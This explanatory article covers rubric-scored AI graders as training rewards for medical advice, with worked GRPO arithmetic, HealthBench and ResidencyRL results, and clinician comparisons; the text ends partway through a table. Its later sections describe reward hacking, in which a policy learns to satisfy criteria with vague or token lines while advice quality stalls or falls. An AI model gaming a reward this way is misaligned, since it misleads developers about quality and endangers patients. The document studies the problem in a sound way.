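# Rubric-scored AI graders as training rewards for medical, legal and financial advice

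## How does a rubric score become a training reward?

Rubric-based reinforcement learning trains a language model on questions that have no single right answer, such as requests for medical, legal or financial advice. The model in training, called the policy, writes several answers to each question. A second language model, the grader (also called a judge or verifier), compares each answer with a rubric, which is a written list of criteria, usually with a weight for each. The grader's marks become one number, the reward, and training adjusts the policy to make answers with high rewards more likely.

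The word rubric comes from education, where it means a marking scheme. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), defines a rubric for language models as a structured set of explicit criteria for assessing outputs. In the finest-grained kind, which the survey calls atomic, each criterion is a yes-or-no statement, so the grader decides only whether an answer does a certain thing, not how well.

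### Four answers to one question

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an early system of this kind for medicine and includes a question from its training data. A 50-year-old man who weighs 65 kg has severe metabolic acidosis, meaning his blood is far too acidic, with a pH of 7.05. How much sodium bicarbonate should he receive in the first four hours? A standard formula multiplies his base deficit (40, a measure of how much alkali his blood lacks) by his weight and by 0.3, which gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq). But the reference answer is about 150 mEq, because a rapid full correction carries risks.

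OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the rubric from that reference answer. Six criteria earn points: applying the formula (5), recommending about 150 mEq (5), explaining why the first correction is only partial (4), showing the steps (3), using the patient's figures correctly (3), and reading the base deficit as a sign of severe acidosis that calls for caution (2). The seventh deducts a point if the answer leaves out the risks of overcorrection.

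The most common way to turn such marks into a reward is additive scoring:

reward = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) ÷ (sum of the positive weights)

A penalty criterion has a negative weight, which lowers the numerator when an answer commits the fault. The denominator includes only the positive weights, which total 22 here. Four invented answers illustrate the arithmetic.

| Answer | Marks | Points | Reward |
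|---|---|---|---|
| A works out 780 mEq, advises 150 and explains the difference and the risks | all six positive criteria | 22 | 1.00 |
| B works out 780 mEq, calls the acidosis severe and in need of care, and advises the full 780 | 5 + 3 + 2 − 1 | 9 | 0.41 |
| C advises 150 mEq and explains the partial correction and its reasons, with no calculation | 5 + 4 | 9 | 0.41 |
| D advises bicarbonate but names no dose and no risk | −1 | −1 | −0.05 |

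B and C tie, although B recommends more than five times the reference dose. Additive scoring allows this because points gained on one criterion can offset points lost on another. Some benchmarks limit this effect. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese medical benchmark with 30 criteria per case, gives no credit to an answer that meets fewer than ten. The threshold comes from physicians' own answers, which met 10.2 criteria on average. Such a threshold still counts criteria, so it would not by itself separate B from C.

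Researchers handle penalties in several ways. HealthBench, OpenAI's medical benchmark, subtracts them as in the table, so a single conversation can score below zero (*Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection*, 2026). In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues credit an answer for each fault it avoids and divide the total by the sum of the weights' absolute values. The reward then always lies between 0 and 1, and the four answers above would score 1.00, 0.43, 0.43 and 0. Gunjal and colleagues reword each pitfall as a positive criterion ("The response avoids misinformation") and add its weight like any other. With the same weights, these last two methods only shift and rescale the HealthBench score, and the training algorithm described below cancels both changes.

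Raising each answer's negative score to 0 would erase the difference between a bad answer and a worse one in a training reward. HealthBench's reference code limits only the average over all conversations to the range from 0 to 1. In *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (2025), Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues test their own company's medical assistant and describe a version that limits every answer's score. In one example, a haemophilia patient's blood pressure keeps falling after treatment for a joint bleed. The assistant earned 7 points for mentioning fluids, lost 10 for never telling the user to call for emergency help, and missed two other criteria worth 18 points in total. Its score is −3 out of 25, or −0.12, which the cut-off raises to 0.

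Systems also differ in how many criteria the grader judges per call. HealthBench uses a separate call for each criterion, as *HealthBench-Psych* (Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses one call that returns all the verdicts.

### From reward to training step

The reward now has to change the policy. The usual algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training a model on mathematics. An older algorithm, PPO, trains a further network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO does without that network and compares each answer with the others to the same question:

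advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

For the four answers the mean is 0.443 and the standard deviation is 0.371. The advantages are therefore:

- A: (1.000 − 0.443) ÷ 0.371 = +1.50
- B and C: (0.409 − 0.443) ÷ 0.371 = −0.09 each
- D: (−0.045 − 0.443) ÷ 0.371 = −1.32

Training makes A more likely, D less likely, and B and C very slightly less likely. Every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer receives the same advantage, so the correct formula in answer B becomes less likely along with the wrong dose. GRPO also uses clipping, which removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set ratio in one update, and a penalty on drift away from a reference copy of the model. The process then repeats with new answers from the updated policy. Gunjal and colleagues drew 16 answers per question from a 7-billion-parameter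 policy and used the small model GPT-4o-mini as the grader.

Because the advantage is relative, an answer needs only to outscore the other answers to the same question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions whose answers score almost the same. Suppose three answers to the bicarbonate question earn 9 points and a fourth earns 11 because it also meets the optional two-point criterion. The fourth answer's advantage is +1.73, higher than the +1.50 that the perfect answer earned above. A single doubtful verdict on a minor criterion can therefore decide what the policy learns from a question. If all the answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from them. Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero in this case.

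*OR Else* (2026) notes that implementations compute the standard deviation differently (the sample formula would give A an advantage of 1.30). It also notes that a later variant, Dr. GRPO, corrects a bias in the original objective that can favour longer answers. Length matters for advice because a longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion.

### Holistic scores and single ratings

Holistic scoring lets the grader decide how much each criterion counts, whereas additive scoring fixes the weights in advance. The grader reads the whole rubric, with labels such as "essential" or "optional", and returns one score for the answer. Gunjal and colleagues call this implicit aggregation; their grader gave a mark from 1 to 10, which they rescaled from 0 to 1. A holistic grader could place C above B because a fivefold overdose outweighs a correct formula. It also might not, and we couldn't tell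 why because it gives no separate verdict on each criterion. Gunjal and colleagues found fixed weights easier to interpret but hard to tune, and holistic scoring did somewhat better in their experiments.

A still simpler reward is a single rating with no rubric, for instance from 1 to 5. The grader sees only the question and the answer, and judges quality by its own standard. Holistic scoring also produces a single score, but its rubric lists the facts that matter in the case, such as the 150 mEq. Cameron R. Wolfe, in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, warns that a grader on a five-point scale may give mostly 3s. GRPO relies on differences in reward within a group of answers, so four answers that all score 3 provide no learning signal.

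### Why advice has no answer key

In mathematics, a program can compare the policy's final answer with the known one, and in coding, it can run the policy's code against tests. Gunjal and colleagues treat each check as a rubric with a single criterion of weight 1. These checks can have gaps, but they apply fixed rules and don't need a grader to interpret the answer.

Advice can rarely be checked this way. Two physicians may order the steps differently, stress different risks and choose different treatments without either being wrong, so a mismatch with a reference answer is weak evidence of an error. Mahmoud and colleagues add that quality in such fields depends on several things, including correctness, completeness, relevance and safety. An answer can be better on one and worse on another.

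Users' questions are often incomplete. In one HealthBench conversation, a user demands a final answer on the cause of a headache and refuses to give any more information. No diagnosis could be right, and the rubric rewards suitable caution and a recommendation to seek professional advice. Missing facts also make answers harder for people to judge. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) found that the odds of disagreement between physicians were 2.55 times as high when a conversation lacked context or was ambiguous as when there was no uncertainty. When the medicine itself was uncertain, the odds hardly changed (1.01 times as high). But missing context accounted for only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

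Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, a paper on the neglect of treatment outcomes in medical AI, observe that collecting data on patient outcomes requires someone to follow each patient over time, and that a clinician never sees how the same patient would have fared under another treatment. They describe a published case of an 87-year-old woman with heart failure and swollen feet. Her physician recognised the swelling as a side effect of one of her drugs, replaced that drug and reduced her diuretic, and she improved. OpenEvidence, an AI service for clinicians, answered the same case from the guidelines and raised the diuretic. Kaul and Khurshid chose this single case themselves, but it shows how a plan can look sound on paper and still be worse than another whose merit becomes clear only later in the illness.

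The reward is computed seconds after the policy writes its answer, before any of this can happen, so it has to be based on what experts consider good advice, either as they state it directly or as they have written it in documents.

### HealthBench as a source of rubrics

The largest collection of such opinion in medicine is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. It contains 5,000 conversations about health and 48,562 criteria for judging the next reply. The criteria come from 262 physicians in 60 countries, according to *Dissecting HealthBench*, and the work took 11 months, according to *Health-SCORE* (2026). A typical conversation has 11 criteria, each worth between −10 and +10 points. Each criterion falls into one of five categories: accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication quality or instruction following. Zheng and colleagues note that language models generated most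 of the conversations, so most are not records of real patients.

Most criteria apply to only one conversation, but 34 of them, the consensus criteria, recur across many. These cover general behaviour, such as referring emergencies promptly or responding properly to uncertainty. At least one of them applies with a positive weight in 3,671 of the conversations. *RubricsTree* (2026) takes its training conversations from these 3,671 and describes the criteria as unambiguous and agreed across raters, which overstates the agreement. Kaul and Khurshid point out that the physicians decided by consensus which criteria are relevant to a conversation, but usually two individuals judge whether a given answer meets them.

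OpenAI designed HealthBench as a test, and developers still use it as one. Flathers and colleagues found it central to the health evaluations in 2026 reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Researchers have also trained models on it. Gunjal and colleagues set aside 1,000 conversations for testing and trained on about 3,500 of the others, in one run with the physicians' own criteria as the reward. Separate test conversations help guard against memorised answers, but they offer less protection against a model learning what this style of rubric rewards, because the test rewards the same things.

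### Goodhart's law and reward hacking

A rubric score is a proxy reward. Training maximises the score instead of the quality of the advice, which nobody can measure directly. Goodhart's law describes the danger, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) states it as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Their experiment gave the law a measurable form for language models. Human ratings were too expensive to collect at scale, so they let a large "gold" reward model stand in for human judgement. From its choices between pairs of answers they trained smaller models to imitate it, and then trained policies to please the imitations. The gold score first rose and later fell, while the imitation's score kept climbing. For reinforcement learning, a simple curve fitted the gold score:

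R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here d measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point (the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard distance between probability distributions), and α and β are constants that depend on the imitation model. With natural logarithms, the gold score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and falls as d increases further. Training the imitation model on more data gave better gold scores and a smaller decline. A penalty on drift, like the one in GRPO, did not measurably improve the gold score at a given distance and acted much like stopping early, although this result may depend on the training settings. The exact curve may not apply to rubric rewards, because the gold standard was itself a model and the imitation models learned from comparisons without a rubric.

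Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward while the intended quality stalls or falls. *RubricArmor* (2026) uses the term more narrowly, only for cases in which the true objective declines, a pattern that *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) also calls overoptimisation. The wider sense is more useful for advice, because a developer who watches only the score will believe the model has improved whether quality stalls or falls. Neither sense requires intent from the policy, since training strengthens whatever behaviour earned the reward.

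Mahmoud and colleagues trace the problem to two sources. The rubric may omit or underweight something important, so that even a grader that makes no mistakes rewards the wrong answer. The tie between B and C is a small example. The grader may also give false credit by marking a criterion "met" when the answer does not meet it. Suppose the grader wrongly accepts B's 780 mEq as a safe dose. B gains 5 points and its reward rises to 0.64. The group's mean rises too, so B's advantage becomes +0.36 and C's becomes −0.24. Because of this one mistake, training makes B's overdose more likely and C's correct dose less likely.

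## What has training on rubric scores improved?

Training on rubric scores has produced large gains on medical benchmarks that use rubrics and smaller gains on tests with an answer key. In blind comparisons, clinicians have also preferred a model trained this way. How strong each result is as evidence depends mostly on who judged it, because a grader similar to the one used in training may reward whatever habits the model learned in training, while clinicians apply a separate standard.

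### Rubrics against single ratings

Gunjal and colleagues ran the cleanest test of the rubric itself, because they kept the policy and the grader the same and changed only the method of scoring. Their medical training set has about 20,000 questions, half of them on diagnosis, and they built a science set of similar size. They compared five rewards:

- a rating from 1 to 10, with no rubric and no reference answer
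- a rating from 1 to 10 against a reference answer
- four general criteria, such as concision and factual correctness, for every question alike
- additive scoring with a rubric specific to the question
- holistic scoring with the same specific rubric

Training with holistic scoring worked best, giving a HealthBench score up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than training with plain ratings. The four general criteria did worse than the specific rubrics, but *Health-SCORE* later used a more careful set of reusable criteria and got results competitive with physicians' case-by-case rubrics.

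A second experiment, which used HealthBench conversations for both training and testing, helps to explain the gain.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Plain rating | 23.9% |
| Rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Holistic, model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Holistic, physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Holistic, model-written rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

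Rubrics that a model wrote from good answers worked about as well as the physicians' own, which makes the method much cheaper. But showing the grader a reference answer closes about two thirds of the 12-point gap between the plain rating and the best rubric. Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest rubric method significantly surpasses rating against a reference, but the difference is 0.3 points. Much of the benefit seems to come from the expert knowledge in the reference answer, with a smaller amount from the checklist format.

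Gunjal and colleagues also had a model make about 3,000 clinician-approved answers slightly worse, for instance by removing a safety warning. Graders of every size picked the original answer more often when they had a rubric, and the smallest graders gained most. The benefit in training was less consistent. With a 7-billion-parameter grader, the trained model scored 26.7% with rubrics and 22.0% without, but with a 14-billion-parameter grader the scores were 25.0% and 24.9%.

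GPT-4o-mini graded answers both during training in the main experiments and in the final test on HealthBench. If it scores some kind of answer too highly, the policy could learn to write that kind of answer and get an inflated HealthBench score.

### A small model that outscored GPT-5

The largest gain on HealthBench comes from *RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a project at the Chinese carmaker Li Auto. The team collected about 110,000 questions, 27% of them medical, and had models write all the rubrics. Several models drafted criteria for each question, and a further step merged the drafts. A model then used two of the best answers to add harder criteria that separate excellent answers from exceptional ones. The medical questions have more than 30 criteria each on average.

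Li and colleagues started from Qwen3-14B-Base, a 14-billion-parameter model without the usual training to follow instructions. They first fine-tuned it on GPT-5.1 answers that had scored well on the rubrics, which raised its HealthBench score from 22.8 to 44.4. Reinforcement learning on rubric scores then raised it to 69.3, above the 67.2 that OpenAI had reported for GPT-5, a far larger model. Qwen's own instruction-trained version, which is a fairer baseline than the base model, scored 46.7, 22.6 points below the final model.

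The quality of the rubrics accounts for part of this. When Li and colleagues trained the model on Gunjal and colleagues' questions, it scored 47.7 with the original rubrics and 62.1 with Li and colleagues' rubrics. The choice of grader mattered less, since reinforcement learning alone gave 60.3 with a 7-billion-parameter grader and 66.2 with the 120-billion-parameter grader they chose.

The small model probably outscored its larger rivals on HealthBench because it learned to cover the points that HealthBench-style rubrics reward. It is unlikely to know more medicine than they do. It beat Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview by 20 points on HealthBench, but a sister model that Li and colleagues trained on science rubrics scored 58.5 on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, against Gemini's 90.8. Some of the rubric points, such as when to seek urgent care, are useful to a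 patient. Others may only raise the score, and Mahmoud and colleagues found that rubric scores can rise while answers get worse.

Li and colleagues removed penalty criteria, which name specific faults, from the reward because the model scored 66.2 on HealthBench without them and 63.2 with them. They attribute the lower score to the grader, which judges negative criteria less accurately. Gunjal and colleagues found no difference when they dropped theirs (37.2% either way). A developer guided by benchmark scores would therefore leave these criteria out. But an average over thousands of conversations can rise even if a few answers become dangerous, so neither result shows that leaving them out is safe.

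In other experiments, the training and test data are even more similar because both come from HealthBench. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) trains on 4,000 HealthBench conversations and tests on the remaining 1,000.

### Rewards for a whole consultation

All of these systems score one answer at a time. *ResidencyRL* (Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues, 2026) instead trained a Google model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, to conduct whole consultations by text. A second copy of Gemini plays the patient for up to 60 turns, and the model being trained can make up to eight tool calls, for example to submit a diagnosis or a treatment plan. The training set has about 57,000 invented cases. In one, a 33-year-old woman has swollen lips and will say only that she takes "a blood pressure pill" unless the model asks for its name. The pill is lisinopril, which can cause dangerous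 swelling. The model asked for the name and identified the drug as the cause. It told the woman only that a clinician would see her shortly, but it submitted a treatment plan to stop the drug and send her to an emergency department.

At the end of each consultation, Gemini 3.1 Pro grades the transcript and the documents with the facts of the case in front of it. The reward combines six scores, each between 0 and 1:

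reward = 3 × (2/9 diagnosis + 3/9 management + 1/9 history-taking + 1/9 communication + 1/9 documentation + 1/9 style) − penalties

A consultation loses 3 points for recommending a contraindicated treatment (one that is unsafe for the patient) and 2 for inventing clinical information. An otherwise perfect consultation that ends with a contraindicated drug therefore falls from 3 to 0 or lower. This is a much stronger deterrent than the one-point penalty in the bicarbonate rubric, but the total penalty is capped at 3, so a second 3-point fault adds no further penalty.

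Liévin and colleagues then tested the policy on 200 new adversarial cases, in which simulated patients play down symptoms, hide facts or resist going to hospital. After training, the share of consultations with a good list of possible diagnoses, including the right one, rose from 81.0% to 88.0%. The share with a missed red flag (a sign of a possibly serious condition) fell from 45.5% to 31.5%. The policy's judgement of urgency did not improve. It understated the urgency in 4.5% of cases, compared with 4.0% before training. On 200 ordinary cases, the share with a good list of diagnoses rose less, from 86.4% to 88.4%.

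These figures come from the same grading system that supplied the reward. Liévin and colleagues acknowledge that the figures mainly show that the policy learned to optimise its training signal, and they use outside tests as their main evidence.

### Gains on different tests

A test with an answer key removes most of the grader's influence. On GPQA-Diamond, Gunjal and colleagues' policy scored up to 7% higher, in relative terms, than one trained on plain ratings. So rubric training can improve more than rubric scores. But they trained this policy on science questions, and answering a multiple-choice physics question is a different task from giving a patient sound advice.

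ResidencyRL provides more direct evidence. It tests the model on two external benchmarks, AgentClinic and CRAFT-MD, in which the model questions a simulated patient and then gives a diagnosis, which the benchmark compares with a known one. It also uses AMIE Mx, which follows each simulated patient over three visits and scores the model with a different rubric from the one used in training, but the grader is again Gemini 3.1 Pro.

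| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| AMIE Mx, management reasoning | 80.1% | 88.4% |
| AMIE Mx, patient communication | 83.7% | 92.2% |
| AMIE Mx, diagnosis and management | 90.4% | 90.7% (not significant) |
| AgentClinic, exam-style cases | 81.4% | 85.6% (not significant) |
| AgentClinic, cases from hospital records | 53.5% | 60.0% (not significant) |
| CRAFT-MD, own diagnosis after a consultation | 58.1% | 62.8% (not significant) |
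| CRAFT-MD, own diagnosis from a full case description | 81.3% | 84.5% (not significant) |
| CRAFT-MD, multiple choice from a full case description | 94.2% | 93.7% (not significant) |

The clearest gains are on AMIE Mx, which is scored by the same model that graded the policy during training. On tests scored against a known diagnosis, the policy usually did a few points better, but chance could explain each difference. On CRAFT-MD, it gained most (4.7 points) when it had to question the patient and then write its own diagnosis. But it also gained 3.2 points when it wrote a diagnosis from a full case description, so better questioning may not explain all of the improvement.

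The policy also did well outside the areas it had trained on. Gemini 3.1 Pro compared both models' plans for 300 cancer cases with specialists' plans. The trained policy scored higher overall in 42.9% of cases and lower in 18.6%. The difference on safety and triage was not significant.

### Blinded clinicians

Liévin and colleagues' strongest evidence comes from board-certified physicians who compared the model before and after training. Both versions handled the same clinician-designed patient cases in the same software, which Google had tuned for the original version. For each case, the physicians read the two consultations in random order, without knowing which version had produced which, and said which was better. Across 97 cases, they preferred the trained version in 87.6%, preferred the original in 10.3% and called the rest a tie. With a sample of this size, the true preference rate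 for the trained version could plausibly be anywhere from about 80% to 93%.

The physicians' verdict is stronger evidence because it was not used as the reward, and because physicians could object to anything in a consultation, even if no rubric mentioned it. ResidencyRL also contains direct evidence that the automated scores overrate the trained policy. In the 12 cases where physicians did not prefer the trained policy, an automated grader using case-specific rubrics still tended to score it higher, by a median of 0.31 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.61 in the cases where physicians did prefer it. The automated score therefore carried some information about quality, but a higher score did not by itself mean that a physician would see an improvement.

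The strength of the physicians' preference varied by question. They favoured the trained policy in 90.7% of cases for the completeness of its history-taking and in 66.0% for its diagnosis. On the safety of the treatment plan, they favoured it in 42.3%, favoured the original in 3.1% and saw no difference in the rest. The two models were about equal on invented facts. Blinding does not hide a model's style, and the trained policy tends to hold longer consultations, so some of the preference may reflect a liking for visible thoroughness for its own sake. In a separate blinded review of cancer cases, oncologists praised the policy's more targeted questions but noted that it often asked several at once, which could overwhelm a patient.

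Ninety-seven cases are also too few to rule out rare harm. Even if physicians had found no dangerous advice in any of them, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 3%. The patients were simulated and could not misunderstand a plan, abandon a treatment or get worse a week later, so the comparison cannot show whether anyone's health would improve. Liévin and colleagues therefore call for studies with real patients.

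The comparison also leaves open how much of the improvement came from the rubric. Unlike the original, the trained policy had practised on thousands of simulated patients, and practice with almost any sensible reward might have helped. Gunjal and colleagues isolated the effect of rubrics, but they used a model to judge their medical results. A stronger experiment would train two policies in the same simulator, one on rubric scores and one on single ratings, and ask blinded clinicians to compare them.

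### What developers disclose

Some developers say publicly that they train medical models on rubric scores. *Baichuan-M2* (2025), the technical report on a Chinese medical model, describes a "verifier system" for reinforcement learning. According to Liévin and colleagues, this system combines a simulated patient with a model that writes clinical rubrics. They also report that Dou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Baichuan-M3*, divided the consultation into four stages, rewarded each one separately, and used both rubrics and a fact checker. Google has published the details of ResidencyRL's reward, including its weights and penalties. But ResidencyRL is a research system, and its reward does not show how Google trains its public Gemini models.

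OpenAI discloses less about training. Its *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) says that physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 example answers. It says that their feedback informs how ChatGPT responds and becomes rubrics that help researchers measure the quality of answers. Both statements are consistent with using the rubrics as rewards, but OpenAI does not say that it does this. The training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes reinforcement learning only in general terms and does not mention health rubrics.

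The same uncertainty applies to perhaps the most impressive result judged by physicians. OpenAI asked physicians to answer health questions with unlimited time and internet access but no AI, and a separate panel of physicians compared their answers with those of its models. The panel reviewed 3,500 answers and rated GPT-5.5 Instant above the physicians. OpenAI does not say whether the panel knew which answers came from a model, or which part of the training produced the improvement. The result is evidence that ChatGPT's health answers have become good, but it doesn't show that rubric rewards made them better.

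## What does a coarse score teach, and how are its boundaries gamed?

A reward can be coarse in three ways. It can have few score levels, such as met or not met, or 1 to 5. Its criteria can be general, such as "gives safe advice" rather than "recommends about 150 mEq". Or the grader can return one score for the whole answer instead of a verdict on each criterion. Papers often use one word for all three, but a reward can be coarse in one way without being coarse in the others. A plain rating from 1 to 5 is coarse in all three ways. The bicarbonate rubric allows only two verdicts per criterion, but its criteria specify the dose, and its seven verdicts can add up to 24 different totals, from −1 to 22.

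Each kind of coarseness loses different information. A scale with few levels produces ties between answers of unequal quality. General criteria leave the grader to supply the medical facts, so answers with different doses can all pass. A single score hides which part of the answer earned it. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, estimate this last loss with a model in which a grader compares two answers and its verdict depends on a weighted sum of their differences on K criteria. With equal weights, one verdict provides roughly 1/K² as much statistical information about a given criterion as a comparison on that criterion alone, or about 1% for ten criteria. Additive scoring, which judges each criterion separately, avoids this loss during grading, but part of the problem returns when the verdicts are combined into one number and every token receives the same advantage.

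General criteria can work as well as case-specific ones. Motwani and colleagues trained a small model with 13 general criteria, introduced one at a time, and had the grader compare answers instead of scoring them. The HealthBench score rose by 14.6%, against 13.5% with case-specific rubrics and 8.3% with standard rubric scoring. However, they built the 13 criteria from HealthBench's own rubrics, so the criteria suited the test unusually well.

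### Tied scores

When every answer in a group gets the same score, the policy learns nothing, even if one answer gives the right dose and another doesn't. Partial ties lose part of the signal. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a group with six rewards of 0.8, one of 0.6 and one of 0. Of the 28 possible pairs of answers, 15 tie. The advantages are about +0.47 for each of the six, −0.28 for the next and −2.56 for the last. Training steers the policy away from the worst answer but can't favor the best of the six.

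Ties become common when grading is very coarse. In one medical experiment in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), an answer earned credit only if it satisfied the entire rubric. In about two thirds of the groups, every answer received the same reward.

A longer scale does not guarantee fewer ties, because a grader may use only a few of the levels. In *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026), a Gemini model scored 2,046 descriptions of play in a moon-landing game from 0 to 10. It gave 731 a 9 and 274 a 0, and half of the pairs it could have told apart were ties. When the same model ranked the descriptions instead, only 2.7% of pairs tied. The task is far from medical advice, but Wolfe warns of similar clustering in graders that give mostly 3s.

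Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards*, tried to prevent tied scores. They dropped questions with fewer than four criteria and shaped the reward to keep the scores of partly successful answers apart. Accuracy on heart-related HealthBench questions rose from 36.2% to 50.2%, compared with 39.6% under ordinary additive scoring and 41.2% under a single holistic rating. They attribute part of the gain to a bonus for questions with long rubrics. But GRPO cancels any factor shared by all the answers to one question, so the gain more likely came from how the reward separated those answers.

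### A one-point difference at full strength

Suppose GRPO is training on eight answers to a question, of which four score 3 out of 5 and four score 4. The mean is 3.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the advantages are −1 and +1. If the scores had been 1 and 5, the mean would be 3 and the standard deviation 2, but the advantages would still be −1 and +1. Because GRPO discards the size of the gap, it reinforces four answers that barely reached a 4 as strongly as four excellent answers in a group where the rest were very poor.

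An answer that alone scores differently from the rest of its group gets an even larger push, as the bicarbonate answer with two extra points did. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) reports that when one answer scores above seven equal ones, its advantage is +2.47 using the sample standard deviation, however small the difference in score.

Dividing rewards by their standard deviation is harmless if the gap between a 3 and a 4 reflects a real difference, but the gap may be only noise in the grader's scoring. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that removing this division improved results when rewards were finely graded but noisy, and made little difference when they were sparse and free of noise.

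Dr. GRPO leaves the division out, so scores of 3 and 4 give advantages of −0.5 and +0.5, and scores of 1 and 5 give −2 and +2. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), this also removes the extra weight that GRPO puts on questions where nearly all answers succeed or nearly all fail. But an answer just above a boundary still scores a whole point higher than one just below it.

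### Crossing the boundary

The incentive at a boundary follows from a short calculation. Suppose a criterion is worth w points and the grader marks it as met with probability p. If an edit to the answer changes that probability to p′, the expected reward changes by

w × (p′ − p)

The quality of the advice is not a term in this expression, so it matters only if it changes the verdict. Suppose a user has a new, severe headache and the criterion is "advises seeking care if symptoms worsen". Four invented answers handle this criterion differently.

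| What the answer tells the user | Likely effect | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about seeking care | The user may wait too long | Not met |
| "See a doctor if it gets worse." | Slightly useful | Met |
| "Go to an emergency department if you develop a fever with a stiff neck, confusion, weakness or trouble seeing." | The user knows what to watch for | Met |
| "If it gets worse, mention it at your next check-up." | Could delay urgent care | Met, on a literal reading |

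Adding the vague line to an answer that lacked it earns the criterion's full weight. Replacing that line with specific warning signs doesn't raise the score, and replacing the warning signs with advice to wait for a check-up doesn't lower it. The reward therefore favours the easiest edit that changes the verdict and ignores improvements and harms that leave the verdict unchanged.

Training favors whichever way of meeting the criterion the current policy is most likely to write, because it can only reinforce what the policy already writes. Suppose that 30 of 100 sampled answers contain the vague line and 2 list the warning signs. If the answers are otherwise equal, both kinds get the same advantage, but training reinforces the vague line 15 times as often. Once almost every answer includes it, the answers tie on this criterion, so the criterion no longer provides a training signal. The policy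 may never learn to list the warning signs.

All of this can happen without a grading mistake, because "See a doctor if it gets worse" does meet the criterion as written. *MetaRubric* (2026) tests for a different fault, "vacuous credit", by removing the evidence that a criterion requires and checking whether the credit remains.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* directly measures these incentives by testing how edits to an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases change an additive reward. Naming a concrete medical item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. Recommending an unnecessary high-risk test changed it by 0.3. If these effects add, an answer could omit its main recommendation, name one such item and still score more than 6 points higher.

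One remedy is to split the criterion, for example into "names at least two warning signs of a serious headache" and "says how soon to seek care". More specific criteria can also help a grader notice errors. But someone still has to decide where to set the boundary for each new criterion, and a policy gets no extra reward for naming a third warning sign if the criterion requires only two.

### Errors among the best answers

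In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that boundaries matter most between answers that are already very good. They start from a known result about training that penalises a model for drifting from its original behaviour. In the ideal outcome, training multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(reward/β) and rescales the total to 1, where a smaller β means a weaker penalty. The multiplier is exponential, so the highest-scoring answers soon dominate. If rewards are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1, the top tenth of answers ends up with 63% of the probability and the bottom half with 0.7%.

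Their theorem assumes that true quality is also spread evenly from 0 to 1, and that the proxy reward may put answers in the wrong order but keeps the same overall spread. The average true quality after training is then

∫₀¹ q(u) e^(u/β) du ÷ [β(e^(1/β) − 1)]

where q(u) is the true quality of answers whose proxy reward is u. Putting numbers into the formula shows what happens if the reward ranks the best tenth of answers in reverse order and everything else correctly.

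| β | Quality with the correct order | Quality with the top tenth reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.91 |

With the error, quality rises and then falls as optimisation gets stronger, as Gao and colleagues also found. Reversing the bottom tenth instead has almost no effect. Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that over-optimisation comes mainly from errors among the highest-scoring answers, and that a reward can guide training well even if it ranks only the best answers correctly.

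The theorem does not cover ties, because they make the spread of rewards uneven. But the same multiplier leaves tied answers in their original proportions to one another. If the top tenth of answers all tied, strong optimisation would level off at a quality of 0.95, the average for that tenth. In this idealised picture, a coarse score stalls progress, and quality falls only if worse answers get higher rewards than better ones. In actual training, however, a policy that can't gain reward from better advice may still gain it from another criterion.

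One method uses strong answers to find missing criteria. GPT-4.1 writes a first rubric for each question. Models stronger than the one being trained provide a pool of answers, which are scored against the rubric. GPT-4.1 then looks for what distinguishes the top two answers and revises the rubric to reflect it, and the process repeats. In one medical case, two strong answers about a patient with serious symptoms tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion that only one of them met, on the need for urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis.

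They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 5,000 health questions and compared it with Qwen3-8B, a finished model of the same size.

| Rubric used in training | Win rate against Qwen3-8B | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | 21.7% | 0.300 |
| Revised on one pair of good answers | 22.4% | 0.291 |
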